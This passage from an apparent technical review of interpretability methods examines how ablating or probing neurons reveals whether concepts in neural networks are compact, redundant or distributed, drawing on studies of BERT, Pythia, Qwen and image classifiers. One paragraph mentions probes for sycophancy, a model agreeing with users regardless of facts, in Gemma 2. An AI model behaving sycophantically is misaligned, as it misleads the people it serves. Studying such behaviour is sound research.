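No single column distinguishes all four concepts. At k = 3, the redundant concept looks distributed and the combined one looks compact. At k = 10, accuracy is at chance for every concept except the distributed one.

Even the full curve can't distinguish every case, since a concept held by one unit would give the same row as the combined pair. To tell these two apart, the experimenter can test sufficiency by overwriting every unit except one and refitting the probe. Refitting is important here too, because a retrained probe and the original can give different results. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares a probe retrained on a few selected neurons with the original probe when all the other neurons are mean-ablated. Random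 subsets of the same size are a useful baseline, because *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on about ten selected neurons work well but probes on random neurons also do better than chance.

A large k is the least informative choice because accuracy falls to chance under every encoding once enough units are removed. Real models can fail well before that point. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), removing a random subset approaching 10% of all neurons reduced a Llama model's accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks.

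### The order of removal

The table assumes a perfect ranking, which sorting by the size of d achieves when units are independent. If a poor ranking places the three units of the compact concept at positions 200, 500 and 800, accuracy stays at 94.3% for the first 199 removals, then falls to 90.2% at k = 200, 81.9% at k = 500 and 50% at k = 800. If accuracy is measured at only a few values of k, the compact concept is easy to mistake for a distributed one.

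Averaging over many random removals hides the steps completely. If one unit out of 1,000 holds the concept, accuracy in any single run is either 94.3% or 50%. A random set of k units includes that unit with probability k/1,000, so average accuracy falls in a straight line between those two values as k increases. Lebedev (2014), in *How to read neuron-dropping curves?*, made this point about brain recordings with a simulation of 50 neurons, only one of which was informative, and recommended plotting a ranked curve and each neuron's individual contribution next to the random average. Lebedev also warned against trusting a narrow spread between random draws when each draw contains nearly the whole population. Two random removals of five units from 1,000 leave almost identical layers, so we learn little from their agreement.

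Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, separately varied how widely the algorithm was spread across neurons and the order in which neurons were removed. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 31, using two learning rules that produced the same algorithm but spread it over about 154 or 254 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, as estimated from the neurons' outgoing weights. Which network looked more robust depended on the order of removal. When they removed the neuron whose loss did the most damage at each step, accuracy fell below 50% after 23 neurons in the concentrated network and 61 in the distributed one. When they removed the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first, the concentrated network stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of its neurons were gone, compared with 20% for the distributed one.

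### Where the curve ends

The floor of the curve is 50% only for two equally common classes. With five balanced classes it is 20%, as *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* notes. With the 31 possible answers in modular addition it is about 3%, so the 50% mark that Sager and colleagues used is far above chance. If 75% of subjects are singular, accuracy for the distributed concept starts at 95.3% and falls to 77.7% after 900 removals, just above the floor, which is now 75%. The baseline also depends on the guessing strategy. *Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space* describes guessing at random in the same proportions as the training labels, which would score 62.5% here. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, returns the floor to 50% for two classes.

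A small test set makes both ends of the curve hard to locate. On 100 balanced sentences, guessing scores between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so the 56.3% accuracy with only the last ten distributed units left could not be distinguished from chance. The fall from 94.3% to 94.2% after ten removals is a difference of about one sentence in a thousand.

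## Probe experiments on stored activations

The ablation tests that need the least compute use stored activations and never run the altered model. The experimenter saves the activations once, overwrites some of them, and scores a frozen or refitted probe on the result. This is fast enough to try hundreds of removals on a laptop, but it only measures what a probe can read from the activations.

### Keeping the top units and zeroing the rest

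Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied two LSTM networks, a translation system with about 2,000 units and a language model. They trained a linear classifier to label each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) and ranked the units by the size of their weights. Then they kept only the top or bottom 10%, 15% or 20% of units, zeroed the rest in the test data, and applied the same classifier. They also trained new classifiers on the kept units alone. For English words in the translation system, the accuracies were:

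| Units kept | Frozen classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

With only the bottom 10% of units, the frozen classifier had an accuracy of 15.8%. This is roughly chance, since a separate test on English parts of speech gave 14.3% when a penalty was strong enough to wipe out the classifier's weights. But a new classifier trained on the same bottom 10% of units got 80.6%, so those units did contain the information. The first classifier had put little weight on them because other units were more useful.

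Dalvi and colleagues zeroed raw activations, which introduces a constant offset. This offset could account for part of the frozen classifier's loss, so it may be a second cause of the gap between the two columns. Their figures don't separate the two causes.

A baseline that gives every word its most frequent tag, without looking at the sentence, scores 91.6% in English. All the retrained classifiers in the table score below that, and the full classifier beats it by only 1.9 points. So a classifier could do well just by recognising the word, and the information spread so widely across the network may be mostly the word's identity.

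Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many top units made up a quarter of the classifier's total weight for each label. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen units, the end of a sentence fewer than ten, and months of the year only a couple. They concluded that open classes, which have many members, are spread across more units than closed ones. The counts also fit the word-identity explanation, since a few units that respond to particular words can cover twelve months but not thousands of nouns.

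### Separating the ranking from the probe

Dalvi and colleagues used one classifier both to rank the units and to test the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argued that this confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking, because a high or low score may be due to the probe rather than the units chosen.

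To separate them, they tested the 768 units in each of layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT for attributes such as number, gender and tense in nine languages, covering 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. They ranked the units by the weights of a linear probe, by the difference in class means, and by greedy selection with a Gaussian probe, which models each class as a bell curve. Then they trained both kinds of probe on the top k units of each ranking, of each ranking reversed, and of a random order.

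In almost half of the 156 cases, the top-ranked units did best, random units next best and bottom-ranked units worst, as expected. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even bottom-ranked units than the linear probe did with its own top units, and sometimes the reverse. The Gaussian probe was also more prone to memorising which words went with which label, which can raise accuracy even when the units are no better. With small sets of units, the linear probe scored higher on those selected with the Gaussian probe than on its own. A fair comparison of rankings therefore uses the same probe throughout and includes reversed and random orders.

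Antverg and Belinkov's second criticism was that a probe finds information encoded in the activations, whether or not the model uses it. To test for use, they put edited activations back into the model and looked at the words it produced. Zeroing about 400 of the 768 units at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, usually left the error rate unchanged, and the ranking used to choose the units made little difference.

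Moving the units towards the other class had much more effect than zeroing them. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting 50 units in the direction of the opposite gender's mean made the model produce the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases. Zeroing 50 units from the same ranking never caused this error and raised the error rate by only about 1%. However, the shift for the highest-ranked unit was eight times the difference between the class means, so the comparison is partly between a large edit and a small one.

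The Gaussian ranking was the most accurate for small sets of units but the least effective at changing the output in these interventions. Ranking by class means usually came last in the probe tests, but it was the most effective at changing the output of multilingual BERT. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, it was about as effective as the linear probe's ranking. The units that are easiest for a probe to read overlap with the units that later layers use, but they are not the same.

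### Probes limited to k units

Another approach is to build a small probe from the start. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights, and the experimenter measures how its accuracy changes with k. This tests whether the k units are sufficient, whereas removing them tests whether they are necessary.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained such probes on MLP neurons in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties of text. One of their methods repeatedly drops the neurons with the smallest weights and retrains the probe, going from k = 256 down to 1. For small k, they also used an algorithm that provably finds the best set from a shortlist of neurons, so a poor choice within the shortlist can't explain a low score.

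The number of neurons needed varied widely. One neuron was often enough to identify text in French or in the programming language Go. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers looked at. Probes for false statements kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons, where they reached 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that these probes were detecting surprising completions rather than falsehood itself.

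A low score at k = 1 and a high one at k = 3 may only mean that the concept combines several simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female footballer, which a model could represent with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. The number of units a concept needs therefore depends partly on how the experimenter defines the concept.

Even when a probe on a single neuron (k = 1) scores highly, other neurons may also predict the concept well. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for two-word phrases such as "social security", between one and five neurons usually stood out, but all of the top 50 in a layer still scored well individually. A sparse probe leaves out the extra neurons because they add nothing to its accuracy. To list them all, the experimenter has to find the best neurons, exclude them, and search again.

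This may be why removing a neuron that a sparse probe had identified often had little effect. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that tracked a person's gender, occupation, or whether the person was alive, but zeroing them one at a time barely affected the model's answers to questions about these facts. They suggested that the model had redundant neurons or had already computed the fact. Zeroing a single French neuron raised the model's prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

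Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, applied k-sparse probes to twelve newer models and 58 concepts, with k from 1 to 64. Some were mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP block with many smaller ones (experts) and send each token to only a few of them. Within these experts, a probe on a single neuron often did nearly as well as a probe on 64. Ordinary (dense) models needed more neurons. Single-neuron probes did clearly better on OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about a billion parameters per token, than on the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many.

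Some of this advantage may come from the design. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the model had sent to it, so the routing had already partly sorted the tokens, and they reported the result for the best expert in the model. This is good evidence that a concept can be compact within one expert. But removing that neuron may not remove the concept from the model, because other experts handle other tokens.

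### A small set that suffices but is not necessary

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, by Paweł Blicharz and Miłosz Grunwald, tests sufficiency and necessity on the same data. The concept is whether a human or a language model wrote a text. For each of six text generators, they took 7,500 texts, half human-written, and ran them through BERT base without further training. They saved the activations of the special token BERT places at the start of each text, from all twelve layers, which gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 units per text.

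Blicharz and Grunwald then trained two probes. They used the first, which had an L1 penalty, only to select units with non-zero weights. It selected 53 to 92 units per run over fifteen runs with different splits of the data. For each generator, 45 to 62 units were selected in at least twelve runs, and they called these the stable set. The second probe had an L2 penalty, took all 9,216 units as input, and stayed frozen through every ablation.

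The table below gives the results for each generator. The middle columns show how many percentage points the frozen probe's accuracy fell when the selected units, or an equal number of random units, were set to their mean values. The last two columns show the results of patching, in which the units in a human-written text take their values from a machine-written text of the same genre.

| Generator | Accuracy, all units | Accuracy, refitted on stable units | Drop, selected units | Drop, random units | Human texts flipped, selected | Human texts flipped, random |
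|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 97.2% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.23% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 | 95.9% | 91.3% | 0.11 | 0.00 | 3.13% | 0.32% |
| MPT-30B | 97.2% | 94.4% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.52% | 0.14% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1% | 93.4% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.73% | 0.12% |
| LLaMA 2 | 98.6% | 96.0% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.07% | 0.11% |
| Cohere | 90.5% | 86.5% | 1.06 | 0.06 | 8.15% | 0.79% |

A new probe could therefore detect machine-written text well from less than 1% of the units. But removing the selected units from the full probe hardly reduced its accuracy. Each test used 1,500 texts, so a drop of 0.11 points amounts to fewer than two texts. The drop was smaller than its standard deviation across runs for every generator except Cohere, which had a real but small drop of 1.06 points, or about 16 texts.

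These results are compatible because the other 9,000 or so units also carry the information. The evidence for this is stronger than a frozen probe usually provides, because the probe kept working. A frozen probe can fail even when the information remains, but it can keep working only if the remaining units carry enough of it. The small set and the other units are therefore each sufficient, so neither is necessary.

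The accuracy formula for independent units gives an idea of how much the information in the two sets overlaps. For GPT-4, an accuracy of 98.8% corresponds to a Σd² of about 20.4, and the stable units' 97.2% corresponds to about 14.6. If all the units were independent, the rest would have a Σd² of only 5.8 and an accuracy of about 88.5%, but the frozen probe stayed at almost 98.8%. The 88.5% is rough because the formula assumes Gaussian units and well-trained probes, but rounding can't explain a gap of ten points.

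Some of the redundancy probably comes from putting all twelve layers side by side. Each layer of BERT adds to the vector from the layer below, so a unit in layer 12 is likely to resemble the same unit in layer 11. Overwriting one leaves the other intact in the saved data. The experiment shows that the full set of 9,216 units is redundant, but not whether the 768 units within any one layer are redundant.

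It is also unclear whether the six sets of units represent one concept. The sets for GPT-4 and GPT-2 share no stable units. When Blicharz and Grunwald chose units using some families of generators and tested them on a family they had left out, accuracy was between 76.3% and 93.7%, compared with 88.6% to 99.7% for a probe on all the units. The signal is therefore partly shared across families and partly specific to each one.

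### Why patching had more effect than removal

Patching the selected units in human-written texts with machine values flipped the label to "machine" about 10 to 16 times as often as patching random units. Copying human values into machine-written texts flipped 0.65% to 5.74% of them, 7 to 12 times as many as random patching. Blicharz and Grunwald describe the signal as easy to inject but hard to erase. Few texts flipped in either direction. Over 98% of human texts kept their label for four of the six generators, and about 92% did even for Cohere.

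Most of the difference between patching and removal follows from the probe being linear. Let D again be the part of the score gap that the selected units supply. In an average human text, those units shift the score towards "human" by D/2 relative to the overall mean. Mean-ablation removes this shift, so the score moves by D/2. Patching replaces it with an equal shift towards "machine", so the score moves by D. Another difference is that accuracy measures net change, so a text that mean-ablation corrects cancels one that it makes wrong, whereas the flip rate counts changes in one direction only.

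A text flips when the shift is larger than its distance from the threshold, so texts near the threshold flip most easily. This fits the high flip rates for Cohere, where the probe was least accurate before patching. Replacing the values of 62 units with those from a Cohere article raised the probe's probability that one human-written news article was machine-written from 0.7% to 65.4%. The same round of patching flipped 47 of 750 human texts.

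The researchers had selected units that were useful for telling the classes apart, so these units were always likely to account for more of the score gap than random ones. The tenfold ratio between the two groups confirms that the selection worked on a second probe and on new texts, but it isn't evidence that the concept is confined to the selected units. Flip rates rose steadily with the number of units patched. For Cohere, patching one unit flipped 0.13% of human texts, ten flipped 0.99% and fifty flipped 5.43%, so no single unit or small group dominated.

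### How the penalty decides which units a probe leans on

Suppose ten identical units carry a signal, and a probe must place a total weight of 2 on them. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights, so it equals 2 however the weight is divided. In real data the units are never quite identical, so an L1 probe tends to put its weight on the cleanest one or two. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights. It equals 2² = 4 if one unit has all the weight, but only 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 if each of the ten has a weight of 0.2, so an L2 probe spreads its weight evenly. Removing one unit therefore removes a tenth of the L2 probe's signal, but can remove all or none of the L1 probe's.

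The result of Blicharz and Grunwald's experiment depends on which probe is tested. The selected units are all the units with non-zero weights in the L1 probe. If they had tested that probe, replacing these units with their means would have given every text the same score, with an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5. The L2 probe lost only between 0.03 and 1.06 points from the same removal. An experimenter who used the same L1 probe to select units and test their removal would see a drop to chance after removing about 74 of 9,216 units, and might conclude that GPT-4's style is localised in those 74, even though the drop would occur however widely BERT spread the information.

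The number of selected units also depends on the strength of the penalty. With 7,500 GPT-4 texts, the L1 probe picked about 18 units under a strong penalty, 80 under the one that Blicharz and Grunwald chose, and 283 under a weak one. For Cohere, the counts were 13, 88 and 642. The amount of data also affects the count: with the same penalty, the probe picked only 9 units from 1,000 GPT-4 texts. These counts therefore don't measure how many units hold the concept. The strong penalty gave more consistent selections across runs, but Blicharz and Grunwald wanted at least 50 units, so they chose the most consistent setting that met this minimum.

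Dalvi and colleagues measured how a probe's accuracy on English parts of speech changed as they strengthened the penalty on its weights. Accuracy was 94.0% with no penalty and fell to 93.4%, 90.9% and 82.8% under three L1 penalties, each ten times stronger than the last. The probe evidently needed many units to distinguish all the parts of speech. An L2 penalty as strong as the strongest L1 penalty left accuracy at 93.7%, because it doesn't force the probe to use fewer units.

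Selecting units one at a time tends to keep redundant units, whereas L1 tends to drop them. Blicharz and Grunwald also picked every unit whose own AUROC was above 0.7 or below 0.3. For MPT-30B, this gave 784 units and an accuracy drop of 6.90 points, compared with 61 units and a drop of 0.05 points for L1 selection. Their text says they ablated everything except the chosen units, but the L1 figures are identical to those for removing the selected units, so the drops almost certainly come from removing the chosen units. If so, removing many correlated units can hurt the L2 probe even when removing a few representatives doesn't. Without a random set of 784 units for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 6.90-point drop comes from the choice of units and how much from their number.

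The same concept can also look distributed or compact depending on the type of unit. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compares two linear probes for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user regardless of the facts, in Google's Gemma 2 models. A probe on the raw residual stream had thousands of small weights and no large ones. A probe on features from a sparse autoencoder had a few large weights and the rest near zero, but it was less accurate. Small weights don't prove that each unit carries little information about the concept, because a probe that spreads its weight across many good copies of the same signal would show the same pattern.

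### What the probe uses and what the model uses

Blicharz and Grunwald call patching a causal test, which is accurate for the probe but not for BERT, because overwriting a layer 5 unit in the saved data doesn't change the values in layers 6 to 12. BERT also has no output that classifies text as machine-written. It was trained to fill in missing words and predict whether two passages belong together, so the only detector in this experiment is the probe that the researchers added.

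The same limit applies when the model does have a relevant output, as it does for grammatical number, because the later layers may rely on different units from the probe. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to trace a model's output back through its layers to the neurons it uses for subject–verb agreement. They found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control which verb form the model preferred.

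## Removing units from a running model

An experimenter can remove units during the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output, and score the network's own answers instead of a probe's. This raises two problems that do not arise with stored activations. An average over many outputs can hide severe damage to one of them, and later layers can compensate for the removed units.

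### Selective units in image classifiers

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Ari Morcos and three colleagues at DeepMind zeroed growing numbers of units in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 images, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They removed the units in random order and repeated each run with ten different orders. In the two larger networks, each unit was a whole feature map.

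Some of the networks learned from correct labels and others from shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. All of them classified their training images almost perfectly before any removal, but the memorising networks lost accuracy after fewer units were removed. Similarly, among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood removal better than the five that did worst. How steeply accuracy falls therefore depends partly on how the network learned, so a steep fall is not by itself evidence of a compact concept.

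The researchers also tested dropout, a training method that silences a random fraction of units at each step. Networks trained this way lost little accuracy until the fraction of units removed exceeded the fraction silenced in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels failed quickly. The researchers had expected this, because a memorising network needs only enough copies of each signal to survive the dropout used in training. The accuracy curves of these networks resemble those for a redundantly encoded concept, which stay flat and then fall suddenly.

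The most disputed result concerned selective units, which respond mainly to one class. For each unit, the researchers took its average activation on its favourite class, μ_max, and its average on all other classes, μ_rest, and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit's selectivity is 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. In the digit network, selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage done by removing a unit (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network, removing more selective units tended to do less damage (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units could be a misleading way to understand a network.

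Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing units did damage individual classes, but that averaging over all classes hid it. They removed single units from AlexNet, an image classifier that they had trained to recognise 365 types of place. Zeroing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Zeroing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, but a drop of that size in one of 365 classes lowers the overall average by only 0.14 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

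With only 200 test images per class, a few of the 365 classes will lose several correct answers by chance, so the worst-hit class will always look somewhat damaged. To test whether chance explained the damage, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units by rotating the layer's activations to a random set of axes, zeroing one coordinate, and rotating back. Removing single units lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing random mixtures did, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect.

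They then removed more units, choosing at each step the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of the same size changed almost nothing. Some of this drop is probably due to the way they selected the units. If they chose units using the same 200 images on which they measured the drop, it would be somewhat smaller on new images.

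The two groups agree that removing one unit rarely changes overall accuracy, and that selectivity predicts that change poorly. They interpret the effect on single classes differently. Zhou and colleagues call selectivity a good predictor of the damage to the class most affected by a unit's removal. Barrett and colleagues, whose review Morcos co-wrote, report a correlation of about 0.22 and call it relatively weak, since many highly selective units were unimportant even by this measure. Selectivity is therefore a poor way to rank units for removal. The experimenter also has to measure the effect on the concept in question, because average performance can hide its loss.

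### Two neurons for grammatical number

Researchers have had a similar dispute about where language models store facts. Dai and colleagues (2022) proposed that a fact such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa" depends on two to five "knowledge neurons" in a model's MLP blocks. When they zeroed these neurons, the probability of the correct answer fell while other words were largely unaffected. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a result shows that the model stores the fact there. They applied the same method to grammar, where it is easier to say exactly what should change.

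The method scores a neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and adding up how strongly the answer's probability responds. It keeps the neurons that reach at least 20% of the top score in at least 70% of prompts. It then moves the 70% threshold up or down until two to five neurons remain. Because the procedure sets the number of neurons, a small number is not evidence that the concept is compact.

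In BERT, the method found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". It selected the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and never for "this" or "that". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several" and "every".

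These shifts in probability rarely changed the answer. On a test of whether BERT gives a higher probability to the determiner that agrees with the noun ("those horses" over "that horses"), suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy from 100% to 94.8%. On three related tests, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons hold concentrated information but that the rest of the model determines the final output. They also doubted that the information was a rule of grammar. Zeroing the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely too, although "scattered rioting" is correct English. The neuron may instead track which words tend to occur near plurals.

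The small drop in accuracy is good evidence that the two neurons are not necessary for agreement in most sentences, but weaker evidence that they contribute little. BERT got every answer right before the ablation, presumably often by a wide margin, so the probabilities could change a lot without changing the answer. Testing how much of the margin depends on other neurons would require removing more of them and measuring the probabilities as well as the accuracy.

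### Forty-six tasks in six large models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of growing k in large language models, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They asked whether language models use separate neurons for abilities that depend on separate networks in the human brain. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains and ran them on six open models from 2024 and early 2025, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks comprised 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning.

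Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table" (are) and "The key on the table" (is). Han and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons with attribution patching, a form of the gradient attribution described earlier. They ran both prompts, recorded each neuron's activation at the last token before the answer, and computed

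score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient.

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and affects the answer. The product estimates how the preference would change if the neuron took its value from the other prompt, without a separate run for each of more than a million neurons. Because the scores come from the last token, they can miss neurons that affect the answer at earlier tokens, such as the subject noun.

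The researchers then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, and overwrote them while the model did a different task. They never overwrote a task's neurons while the model did that same task, since damage would have been unsurprising. They mainly used counterfactual ablation, which replaces each neuron's value with its value on the paired prompt that has the other answer.

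According to the main text, accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. The supplement's averages over the six models are 23.5 and 2.7. The main-text figure appears to be an average over pairs of tasks, and about two thirds of the same-domain pairs are in formal reasoning, the domain with the largest drop. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the same-domain figure to 19.1 points.

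| Domain of the removed neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The evidence is strongest for language and weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant. The cross-domain removals are also a matched control, because they overwrite the same number of high-scoring neurons.

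The neurons selected for two tasks in the same domain were mostly different. On average, neurons selected for both tasks made up 12.9% of those selected for either, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the two sets are equal in size, a 12.9% overlap means they share about 23% of their members. So removing one task's neurons substantially damaged a related task while overwriting less than a quarter of that task's own top neurons.

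Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could explain the overlap. Han and colleagues tested four measures of prompt similarity, and none recovered the four domains as well as neuron overlap did. They also ran the ranking on GPT-2 small, an early model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. They found separate neurons for language but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. Both checks concern which neurons the ranking selects, whereas the ablations test what those neurons do.

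### Selectivity falls as k grows

Han and colleagues repeated the ablations on one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, using sets of four different sizes. The model has 64 layers with 27,648 MLP neurons each, or about 1.77 million in total. The approximate counts in the second column are based on this total.

| Share removed | Neurons removed | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
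| 0.05% | 900 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,800 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 17,700 | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 88,500 | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The 18.3 in the second row gives each domain equal weight. The supplement's other average for this model, at the same 0.1%, is 24.0.

Removing the first 900 neurons did far more damage per neuron than removing any later group. Doubling the set to 1,800 lowered performance within the domain by only another 3.3 points. Going from 1% to 5% removed about 70,800 more neurons and lowered performance by another 14.0 points within the domain and 10.4 points elsewhere, so these extra neurons were barely selective. In the BLiMP experiments described earlier, random removals likewise caught up with targeted ones as the share removed rose from 0.5% to 5%.

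The curve most likely reflects a core of specialised neurons with a long tail of less specialised ones. If a domain depended only on a compact set of 900 neurons, removing more would have done little further damage, and if it were spread evenly, removing the first 900 would not have done a third of the damage of removing 88,500. But the ranking is approximate, so part of the tail could be specialised neurons that were ranked too low.

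The choice of summary also matters. As k increased, the ratio between the two drops fell from 12.9 to 2.6, but the difference between them grew from 13.8 to 26.4 points. A researcher could therefore pick a small k, where the ratio is high, to show that the neurons are specific, or a large k, where the drop is big, to show that they are important. Reporting both drops at every k avoids this choice.

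### Counterfactual values do more damage than removal

All the figures so far come from counterfactual ablation, which does more than remove information because it gives the neurons values that point to the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the test with the other two replacements on the top 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell of the table gives the drop within the domain, followed by the drop in other domains.

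| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Across the four domains, the drop within a domain averaged 18.3 points with counterfactual values, 4.5 with the mean and 5.0 with zero. So roughly three quarters of the 18.3-point drop in this model came from injecting misleading values. Zero-ablation caused a larger drop than mean-ablation in language and physical reasoning, and a smaller one in the other two domains.

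The domains separated under all three replacements, so the separation is unlikely to be an artefact of one of them. The choice of replacement does change the conclusion about whether the neurons are necessary. With these neurons set to a constant, the model still answered most questions in the domain correctly, so it could largely work without them. The two edits' effects on the model's answers differed by more than the factor of two that separates their effects on a linear probe's score. This can happen even in a linear system, because doubling the shift can more than double the number of flipped answers.

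Han and colleagues also examined how ablation changed Qwen2.5-32B's written answers. They zeroed the top 5% of neurons for either language or physical reasoning, then asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made errors of syntax and word form. Removing the physical-reasoning neurons left its sentences grammatical but led to wrong conclusions, such as that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. This is the double dissociation that Teuber looked for in patients, but shown on only one question. The researchers chose 5% so that the effects would be visible in one answer, but ablations of that size were the least selective in the earlier tests. Wider checks on the model's output are needed to establish whether it still generates normally after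 such a removal.

### Circuits that suffice but are not necessary

It is hard to know whether a ranking has found the right neurons in an ordinary language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small five-layer model whose neurons are easier to interpret, and trained it on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, and for each token the model keeps only the eight largest activations in the layer and sets the rest to zero. Zero is therefore the normal value of almost every neuron, so zero-ablation is less likely to produce activations unlike those the model saw in training.

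For each of 16 prompts, Korznikov and colleagues searched for a small set of neurons, a circuit, that accounts for the model's next word. They measured two quantities:

- Faithfulness, F: the probability of the word when every neuron outside the circuit is zero, divided by its normal probability. An F of 1 means that the circuit is sufficient.
- Completeness, C: the probability of the word when the circuit's own neurons are zero, divided by its normal probability. A C of 0 means that the circuit is necessary.

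After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons alone reproduced 96% of that probability. Zeroing them left 20% of it, while zeroing eleven random neurons left 99.8%. Of the 16 prompts, 15 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons with an F of at least 0.95, and the median circuit size was 12. The fair comparison for that size is the number of neurons that were on, rather than all 40,960. At most 40 are on for any token, so a ten-word prompt involves a few hundred.

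Removing a sufficient circuit had very different effects on different prompts:

| Predicted word | Neurons in the circuit | Probability left after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 1% |
| cry | 15 | 1% |
| eat | 11 | 20% |
| tall | 8 | 53% |
| read | 10 | 60% |
| treasure | 12 | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | 91% |

For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 91% of the word's probability. Removing 50 neurons did not bring it below 20%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways that support the same word. The probability of "door" after "She put on her shoes and ran out the" fell more abruptly, from 71% of its original value with 20 neurons removed to less than 20% with 27 removed.

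The text-detection study found the same pattern in BERT's activations, where a small set of units was enough for a new probe but removing them barely affected the old one. Here the pattern appears in a model's own predictions. At k = 3, an experimenter who tested only sufficiency would call the "mirror" prediction compact, while one who tested only necessity would conclude that those neurons hardly matter.

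### Self-repair

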